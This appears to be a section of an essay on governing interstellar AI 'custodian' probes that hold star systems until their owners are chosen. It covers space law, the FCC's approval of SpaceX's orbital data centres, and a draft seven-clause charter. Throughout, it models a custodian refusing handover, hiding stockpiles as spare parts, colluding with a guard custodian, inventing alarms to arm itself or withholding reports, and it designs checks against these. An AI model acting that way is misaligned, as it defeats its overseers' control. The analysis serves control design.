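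A US law of 2015 lets American citizens own and sell the resources they obtain from asteroids and elsewhere in space, and disclaims US sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan also allow private ownership of space resources by law. But the American law covers citizens "engaged in commercial recovery". A custodian that holds material for strangers is hardly doing that, and a government that sends a probe is not a citizen. National laws also do not oblige other states to recognise the title they grant.

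The Moon Agreement of 1979 is stricter. Under Article 11, the Moon and its resources are the common heritage of mankind, nobody can own resources still in place, and a structure on the surface gives its builder no right to the ground beneath. Members must set up an international regime for mining once mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China have not. The agreement also applies only within the Solar System, so it could restrain someone dismantling Mercury but not a custodian at another star.

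Taking these rules together gives the following result, which no court has tested.

| Part of the system | Probable owner | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The planet before anyone digs | Nobody | None, while the treaty lasts |
| Ore that the custodian has dug out | The sender, if its national law grants title | Other states may not recognise the title |
| Collectors built on the surface | The sender | Article VIII may cover only things made from parts sent from Earth |
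| Collectors built in orbit | The sender, as their maker | No treaty mentions them |
| The orbits and the starlight | Nobody | A full swarm uses all of both |
| The place where the planet was | Nobody | There is nothing left there to own |

The distinction between owning a place and owning what comes out of it works for a small mine, because the place survives. States that accept space mining compare it to fishing, in which a fisherman owns the catch but not the ocean. Dismantling a planet is more like taking the ocean. A court could reasonably decide that removing all or half of a planet is appropriation "by any other means" under Article II, and that the sender had no right to the material. Nobody knows how much a sender could remove before a judge would call it appropriation.

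Land law on Earth usually gives the opposite result from the table. If someone builds a house on another person's land, the house normally goes with the land. Under Article VIII, a structure built in space does not go with the site in this way. An allocation that gave the owners only "the star system" might therefore give them the star but not the collectors made from its planet, which would still belong to the sender or whoever had inherited its property.

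A sender could avoid this by giving up its title before launch, most naturally through a trust, in which one party holds property for the benefit of others. A trust can benefit people who have not been chosen yet, but many legal systems limit how long the choice can stay open. In England and Wales the limit for a private trust is now 125 years. Wyoming allows 1,000 years for movable property, which only just covers the waiting period in the 100-light-year example. Charitable trusts escape most of these limits, and states could avoid them by treaty. But a trustee who misbehaves answers to a court, which brings back the original difficulty. The trust would settle who ought to have the swarm, which would help mainly against claims by the sender and its heirs.

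### A million satellites in orbits that nobody owns

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial radio frequencies, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres in a part of space with no agreed owner. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) had quoted the company's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star. SpaceX thus presents the project, called Starmind, as the beginning of a swarm of collectors around the Sun.

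The FCC cannot grant ownership of an orbit, but its conditions favour whoever builds. SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). If it misses these deadlines, its authorisation lapses (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan*, 2026). The FCC sets them so that nobody can hold unused frequencies that others want. In a disputed sea, by contrast, a state that hurried to build before any agreement would break the law.

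Under these deadlines, the company can also keep its permission for a million satellites for seven years without launching any, and for two more years with a single satellite in orbit. Canales (2026) reports in *Starmind* that the FCC required no bond, so SpaceX has no deposit to forfeit if it never builds. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, partly because SpaceX's goal needs thousands of launches a year and about 145 are approved or cleared for its Starship rocket. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the application.

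Amazon's satellite subsidiary and the American Astronomical Society also opposed SpaceX's plan. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports concerns about collisions and failed disposals. Smith adds that the FCC considered effects on astronomy and the environment outside its jurisdiction. RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*, drawing on Ars Technica's reporting, explains that under a policy adopted in October, the FCC treats activity in space as outside US territory, so US environmental review law does not apply. Astronomers, who use the sky without owning it, had no other body to appeal to.

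In one respect the FCC acted more like a court supervising a receiver. It accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres, and the company must submit a final plan before it puts any higher. Canales notes that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all of the satellites above that height. The FCC also withheld permission to leave dead satellites in high orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun.

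The higher satellites matter more because mistakes there last longer. Drag from the upper atmosphere usually brings down a dead satellite at 500 kilometres within years or decades, but one at 1,000 kilometres can stay up for 1,000 years or more. The FCC can fine SpaceX or withdraw its licence, since the company has offices and bank accounts in the United States, but it has no means of removing a satellite that no longer responds to commands.

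## Choosing the level and writing its limits

A custodian that stops obeying is as far beyond recall as a dead satellite, so the sender has to choose the level of activity and its limits before launch. The owners can end up with less than the whole system because time or construction uses part of it up, because a rival takes it, or because the custodian keeps it. No published work seems to combine these risks, but a simple formula can:

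S = n × k × h

S is the share of the system's value that the owners can expect to receive. Its three inputs are n, the share left after natural loss and building; k, the chance that no rival takes the system during the waiting period; and h, the chance that the custodian then hands it over. Theft of the signing key lowers k. So does a breakdown, because a broken custodian leaves the star unguarded but does not keep it from anyone.

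A step up from level 0 to level 1 pays when n₁ × k₁ × h₁ is larger than n₀ × k₀ × h₀. If both levels leave the same n, this becomes

k₁ / k₀ > h₀ / h₁

The step is justified only if it raises the chance of keeping rivals out by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of a handover. Since k cannot exceed 1, a custodian whose h is below k₀ × h₀ cannot be justified, however heavily armed it is.

The probabilities in the table are invented, and n is 1 throughout. The middle row is an unarmed custodian with a collector swarm in escrow. Its running industry helps it against a rival that lands and starts building, but also makes it easier for the custodian than for a seed to keep the star for itself.

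| Level | h | k, few rivals | Delivered | k, many rivals | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant seed | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.891 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| Swarm in escrow | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.874 | 0.70 | 0.665 |
| Armed guard | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

The armed guard does as well as the seed when there are few rivals and far better when there are many. With many rivals, it would match the seed even if it refused to hand over the star almost half the time.

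The swarm's result depends almost entirely on k. Building one in advance at a Sun-like star saves the owners at most one part in 11 million of the star's light over 1,000 years, so n barely changes. The saving is larger at heavy stars. A star of ten solar masses shines for 20 million years or more, at least twice as long as the rough cube rule gives. It loses about a twentieth of its light in a million years, so a seed left there that long has an n of about 0.95. A custodian that saved all of that light could have an h as low as about 0.94 and still match a seed with an h of 0.99.

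The formula treats a star that a rival takes as worthless, which is often too harsh. Suppose that it keeps a share u of its value because the rival puts it to some use, while a star that the custodian keeps is worth nothing. Leaving out n, the formula becomes

S = k × h + (1 − k) × u

With many rivals, the seed and the armed guard now tie when u is 0.8, meaning that rivals would use the star 80% as well as its owners. Above that, arming does harm on average, even though it protects far more stars from rivals. With few rivals, arming does worse than the seed whenever u is above zero. But if a disobedient custodian would use the star as well as a rival would, then with many rivals arming is again better for any u below 1. A sender therefore has to decide whether it would be worse to lose the star to other people or to its own machine.

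### Losing stars one at a time or all at once

Two designs can deliver the same number of stars on average but carry very different risks of delivering none, which matters a great deal to a sender with many probes. Suppose it sends 1,000 of one design and there are few rivals. Seeds and armed guards both deliver 891 stars on average. Rivals take each star independently, so the seed fleet almost always loses about 100 to them. A flaw that makes a custodian refuse to hand over its star is in every copy, so all of them would fail together. The seed fleet therefore has a 99% chance of delivering about 900 stars and a 1% chance of delivering none, while the armed fleet has a 90% chance of delivering about 990 and a 10% chance of delivering none.

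With many rivals, the choice is between seeds, which give a 99% chance of about 500 stars, and an alternative that gives a 90% chance of about 950. People who think 400 stars would serve them nearly as well as 900 should choose the seeds, despite the much lower average.

A sender could also split the fleet, placing seeds at 500 stars and armed guards at another 500. The outcomes below assume many rivals and that flaws in the two designs are independent.

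| What works | Chance | Stars delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Both designs | 89.1% | about 725 |
| Only the seeds | 9.9% | about 250 |
| Only the armed guards | 0.9% | about 475 |
| Neither | 0.1% | none |

The mixed fleet averages 675, well below the 855 of a fully armed fleet, but the chance of losing everything falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. A mixture can't beat the best single level on average, so it is worth having only as insurance against total loss.

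The insurance works only if each failure stays at its own star. If flawed armed guards can launch at their neighbours, they take the seeds' stars as well, and the chance of total loss rises back to at least 10%. The mixed fleet would then be as dangerous as a fully armed one and deliver fewer stars. The designs also have to differ in the parts that matter, including the AI and the signature-checking software. Forethought's tradeoff between variety and security applies to levels as much as to designs, because adding an armed design to a fleet of seeds adds a new way for the fleet to fail.

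Rivals may also appear at many stars at once. A power with a complete swarm around the Sun could send seeds to all 1,000 stars together, and someone who stole a key could claim them all unless each star had its own key.

A sender could use distance to decide which stars get more active custodians. A seed that needs 40 years to build its defences is ready for a half-light-speed rival from home if its star is at least 40 light-years away. Factories built in advance would raise k most at the roughly 1,000 stars closer than that. People at home can also supervise custodians there best, since a question and its answer take at most 80 years instead of 200. But a disobedient custodian there would be close to everyone in the Solar System, which is a reason to give it factories and short-range lasers, and nothing that reaches other stars.

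### A treaty, a rival under way, another civilisation

If a treaty actually binds everyone who can launch, even a seed's k is close to 1. At a k of 0.999, arming could add at most one part in 1,000, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered h by less than that, which nobody could promise.

It is unclear how long such a treaty would bind anyone. In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) compare the Outer Space Treaty, which has 118 state parties, to the League of Nations. They are astronomers, not lawyers, and they think the treaty rests on goodwill because it has no real means of enforcement and no way to settle disputes for good. They still call it the best option so far. 80,000 Hours warns that a serious delay in space may need more agreement than governments can reach, because companies stand to gain from a growing industry and states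 fear that others will dominate space. It sees more promise in agreeing in advance how to allocate property and restrict weapons.

The seed and the armed guard tie if the treaty has an 80% chance of lasting all 1,000 years and the many-rivals figures apply if it fails. That chance corresponds to a 2.2% risk of collapse in each century. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted 59 years, too short a record to distinguish a 2% risk per century from a 20% one. A charter can avoid relying on either estimate by keeping the custodian unarmed for as long as the treaty holds.

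Once a rival has set out, the custodian's defence depends on how much it can build before the rival arrives. Suppose a rival leaves the Solar System in year 500 for the custodian's star, 100 light-years away, at half the speed of light. A warning reaches the custodian in year 600 and the rival arrives in year 700. Even if industry doubles only every six years, a 500-tonne seed that starts building as soon as the warning arrives will have grown to about 50 million tonnes. That is not enough for the defences described earlier, but it is 100,000 times the mass of a 500-tonne rival that has just landed, a lead that may make weapons unnecessary. If the rival travels at 90% of light speed, the custodian has only 11 years to build. Its lead would then be about 2,000 to one if industry doubles every year, and less than four to one if it doubles every six years.

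In the formula, k might be 0.1 when staying asleep and 0.9 when waking. An h of 0.11 would then be enough to justify waking, unless a rival's use of the star would be nearly as good as the owners'. If h is 0.9 after waking, waking and staying asleep are equally good when u is about 0.89.

Some rivals may have a decisive lead before they launch anything. The essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* roughly estimates that, in a race to build collectors around the Sun, a competitor who starts four years late would have to invest 80 times as much to catch up, and one who starts five years late 150 times as much. The first builder might briefly pass for an asteroid miner, although the essay gives this only about a 20% chance of working. People at home should therefore warn their custodians when the collectors appear, without waiting for the launch.

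The approaching craft may also be another sender's custodian, with its own charter and no intention of taking anything. Two dormant seeds from different senders can share a star, and each would witness what the other does. A charter should let its custodian ask a newcomer its purpose before treating it as a rival.

Another expanding civilisation is a threat only if the wait is very long, since even the grabby aliens model gives no more than a 1% chance of a meeting within several million years. Such a civilisation would bring the industry of many stars, and one armed probe would make little difference against it. Suppose k is 0.010 for a seed and 0.012 for an armed guard. Arming passes the test, with 0.0108 against 0.0099, but the owners can expect about 1% of the star either way. Ending the wait would help them more, because the newcomers would then meet settled systems with industries of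 their own. The charter therefore needs a duty to report such a civilisation, and there needs to be a rule at home that a report brings the allocation forward. Weapons could make matters worse, because aliens would see a laser but could not read the charter that limits its use. A race against aliens gives the sender no reason to drop its limits, since the instructions containing those limits add almost no mass and do not slow the probe.

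### Reversible steps first

A custodian can switch off a telescope, but it can't put a planet back together. Economists have a way to put a price on that difference. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land now or keep it for a while, when development is permanent and people will learn more about its consequences later. Keeping the land has an extra value, because whoever decides later can use what they have learned. Using the later notation of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, slightly simplified, this option value is

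E[ max(B₀, B₁) ] − max( E[B₀], E[B₁] )

B₀ is the later benefit if the land stays as it is, B₁ is the later benefit if somebody has developed it, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the expected benefit if people learn first and then choose, and the second is the expected benefit if they choose now. The first is always at least as large as the second.

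Suppose a custodian could dismantle a planet to build a swarm before the allocation, and the head start would be worth 1 unit to the owners. There is a 90% chance that they will want the swarm, which would then be worth 10 more, and a 10% chance that they will want the planet whole, in which case losing it would be worth −60. Building now has an expected value of 1 + 9 − 6 = 4. Committing now to build after the allocation, whatever the owners want, has an expected value of 9 − 6 = 3. A sender that compared only these two would build at once. But if the custodian waits and the owners build only if they want the swarm, the expected value is 9. The option value is therefore 9 − 3 = 6. Waiting beats building now by 5, because it gives up the 1 unit from the head start.

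Waiting isn't always the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, correct an economist who had confused the option value, which is never negative, with the net advantage of waiting, which can be. If the head start were worth 7 units, building now would give 10, compared with 9 from waiting. Arrow and Fisher had likewise argued that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, but that people must still weigh the remaining benefits against the costs.

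The result also depends on somebody learning something in the meantime, which Fisher points out is the only reason postponing a decision has value. If a custodian stays dormant through 1,000 years of deadlock at home, it preserves the option, but nobody has become better able to use it.

Some information can be gained only by building, and Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some building. In their example, an oil company has to drill off the California coast to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. They add that the result depends on how much development it takes to get the information. A custodian would also have to build to learn whether an escrow lock works, but one small block of collectors and a rehearsed handover would answer most of that question. Finding out what the owners want done with the planets doesn't require building, because people can debate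 that without touching any. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, finds that some of the theory's conclusions need changing when the developer can choose any amount between nothing and everything. A custodian has that choice, so the formula supports starting small better than it supports any exact limit.

This suggests starting with telescopes and a relay, then building factories on one asteroid, then a capped number of collectors, and leaving planets untouched until the owners decide what to do with them. Weapons are hard to place in this order because, although machines can dismantle a laser, a neighbour that armed in response may not disarm.

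The argument against going slowly is that a rival may take the star first. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both sides of a decision can be irreversible. Its example is a fishing fleet, which is hard to convert to other uses. Losing a star to a rival is as permanent as dismantling a planet. In the planet example, waiting is worth 9 units only if the star is still available to the owners. If building now would make the star safe, and waiting leaves less than a 44% chance of keeping it, the custodian should build now. A sender that expects many fast rivals can therefore accept the theory of option value and still reject the dormant seed.

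The strength of this objection depends on the length of the wait, which may be much shorter than 1,000 years. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI-assisted thinking might make more progress in a few years than people could in 1,000. If so, most of the problem would disappear. In the 100-light-year example, the probe takes 200 years to arrive and a message takes 100, so news of any allocation made in the first century would reach the custodian by the time it landed. A reader of the essay doubts that AI can reason this broadly and expects reflection to go at human speed. The reader also worries that a disaster could end the debate, and that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people test them against the world, and so would rather reflect and expand in parallel. Launching seeds during the debate would partly do this, though sleeping seeds would provide little of that testing.

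### A charter in seven clauses

For a star 100 light-years away and a wait of 1,000 years, a charter could set out its limits in seven clauses. The wording is a draft, and no sender has adopted anything like it.

> 1. The custodian may use at most one ten-millionth of the star's light. It may hold no more machinery, assembled or in parts, than that use requires, and may take material only from asteroids.

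At one doubling a year, owners starting from this cap would need 23 years after the handover to finish building the swarm. The cap's wording on machinery matters as much as its number, because a custodian could stockpile folded collectors without ever breaking the energy limit. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, collectors at the cap could power the lifting of enough material each year for about 100 times their own area. Over 900 years, the custodian could store nearly 1% of a complete swarm, and would then need seven years to finish instead of 23.

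The clause would probably fail because a forbidden stockpile could pass as spare parts. Observers at home could not help much. Dust in the inner Solar System catches roughly a ten-millionth of the Sun's light, so a swarm at the cap would look like ordinary dust. Suppose observers could recognise machinery once it caught one part in 10,000 of its star's light. A custodian doubling its industry every year would reach that point ten years after breaking the cap. It would complete its swarm 13 years later, 87 years before the first evidence reached home. The useful signs, such as more missing asteroids than the machinery accounts for or waste heat above the allowance, are local, so somebody other than the custodian has to be there to see them.

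> 2. The custodian may send nothing out of the system except reports to the sender and to the possible owners.

A sender that can launch directly from home loses little if its custodians never spread beyond their stars. The restriction would hurt a humanity that had lost its home system, because it could no longer launch from there.

The first clause does not enforce the second. A custodian at the energy cap has about 4 × 10¹⁹ watts. Ten seconds of that power could launch a 31-tonne craft at half the speed of light, which could carry a 30-gram seed to another star. A custodian could also transmit its own software to any machine that would run it, which is why the second clause names the recipients.

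The first sign of a breach would be the launcher, because reaching that speed takes either a very long launcher or acceleration that would wreck most cargo. After launch, the only sign would be machinery at a star to which nobody had sent any. Forethought suggests matching the strictness of surveillance to the harm, so that its watchmen could let a little tax evasion pass but would have to be extremely reliable about vacuum decay. On that principle, a custodian should be queried for digging up one asteroid too many, but building a launcher should bring the strongest response the charter allows.

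> 3. Nothing that anyone builds, spends or does at the star counts for or against them in the allocation. The sender gives up title to everything the custodian makes, and no rule against interference protects those works from the owners.

The first sentence borrows from the Antarctic Treaty. The last is there because a ban on appropriation doesn't stop early arrivals from gaining an advantage. Barentine and Venkatesan expect the first nations on the Moon to take the best sites. They expect the Outer Space Treaty's rules against harmful interference to then limit latecomers to whatever doesn't disturb those nations. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, proposes an international understanding of the treaty that makes such de facto grabs clearly illegal.

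Under this clause a sender gains nothing from its probe, so it has less reason to pay for one, and the possible owners may have to share the cost. Of the seven clauses, the failure of this one would be the easiest to notice, because it would happen at home. The sender's negotiators would start to mention what the probe had cost or ask for first refusal or a long lease in return, or the sender would pass a national law registering the collectors as its property.

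> 4. One custodian builds and another guards. Different makers supply them, and neither can repair, reprogram or command the other.

Separation can raise h or lower it, depending on what each custodian could do alone. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the builder turns against the owners and a 10% chance that the guard does, independently. If keeping the star takes both of them, the owners lose it only 0.5% of the time, and h is 0.995. If either could keep it alone, h is 0.855, which is worse than with a single armed guard. An armed guard probably could keep it alone, so the design has to make the guard's weapons depend on power that the builder controls. This weakens the defence, because a breakdown in either custodian disables the weapons. If each has a 5% chance of breaking down, there is about a 10% chance that the weapons will not work when a rival comes.

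Using two systems also requires two payloads and nearly twice the launch energy. The arrangement fails if the two come to share aims, either through similar training or through centuries of contact only with each other. A guard that shares the builder's aims might stop reporting small breaches. The sender can test for this by giving the builder sealed orders, fixed before launch, to commit a few harmless breaches at unpredictable dates. If the guard's report omits one, people at home will know that something is wrong, but only a century later.

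> 5. The custodian may build weapons only after a signed warning from home, or after the builder and the guard both detect an approaching craft that does not answer. It builds factories first and short-range lasers last, and it dismantles the lasers if no rival arrives within 50 years of the expected date.

The fastest rivals may arrive before the custodian is ready, but the sender saves the h that a standing armed guard would lose during the centuries when nobody comes.

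False alarms are the main way this clause could fail. If a rival comes to one star in ten during the waiting period, and each custodian has one false alarm in that time, ten alarms in eleven are false. The order of building therefore matters, because a false alarm that leads only to factories does much less harm than one that leads to lasers. A custodian that wanted weapons could invent an alarm, and a rival in control of the transmitters at home could suppress a real one. Other observers can check for invented alarms. If a custodian reports an approaching craft, but neither the Solar System nor the neighbouring custodians saw a launch or a braking flare, the craft was either very well hidden or not there. Lasers still in place 50 years after the date are a clearer sign of fraud.

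> 6. Every group of possible owners may inspect the probe before launch and place a sealed instrument aboard. Each instrument sends a report home every ten years, signed with its own key.

Inspectors sent after launch would arrive far too late, so the instruments have to travel with the probe. They take up payload, and inspection before launch reveals the design to people who may build rival probes. Publishing the design need not reveal the seed's location if the custodian hides it in an icy body picked at random after arrival.

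The instruments will probably share the custodian's transmitter, because a small package can't carry one strong enough to reach home. The custodian could not forge a signed report, but it could refuse to send one. Missing reports are therefore the sign of failure, though their cause may be unclear. If one series stops, that suggests a broken instrument. If all of them stop in the same decade, either the transmitter has failed or the custodian has stopped passing them on, and people at home would have to decide which without being able to ask. An instrument's makers could also have it send false reports to provoke a quarrel with the sender, which is a reason to have at least three instruments.

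> 7. Custody ends 1,000 years after launch unless the possible owners jointly renew it. If they do not, the custodian dismantles its weapons, returns to dormancy, and from then on answers to a body that the sender does not control.

MacAskill recommends that major new institutions come with clauses requiring people to reauthorise them after a set time. His example is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements. Negotiations for definitive agreements started five years later, and those came into force four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. A sender that wants the rest of the world to trust its probe has the same reason to set a date by which its terms must be reauthorised.

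The hard part of an expiry clause is deciding what happens if there is no agreement. If custody continued, the sender could benefit from delay. If the star became open to anyone, rivals would time their arrival for the expiry date. Transferring the custodian to a body the sender does not control gives the sender a reason to settle, but it may give whoever controls that body a reason not to. For this star, a renewal has to leave home by year 900 to arrive by the written deadline of year 1000.

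A custodian's powers can expire even when everything at home has gone silent, because the custodian needs only its own clock. Expiry should therefore only reduce its powers. Someone who jams the renewal can then make the custodian go dormant again, which might suit a rival, but cannot make it build or arm. This arrangement could fail if renewal became a habit, which would show in the record as votes without debate, each a little earlier than the last. It could also fail if the custodian kept giving off heat after the charter required it to go dormant, suggesting that it was still active.
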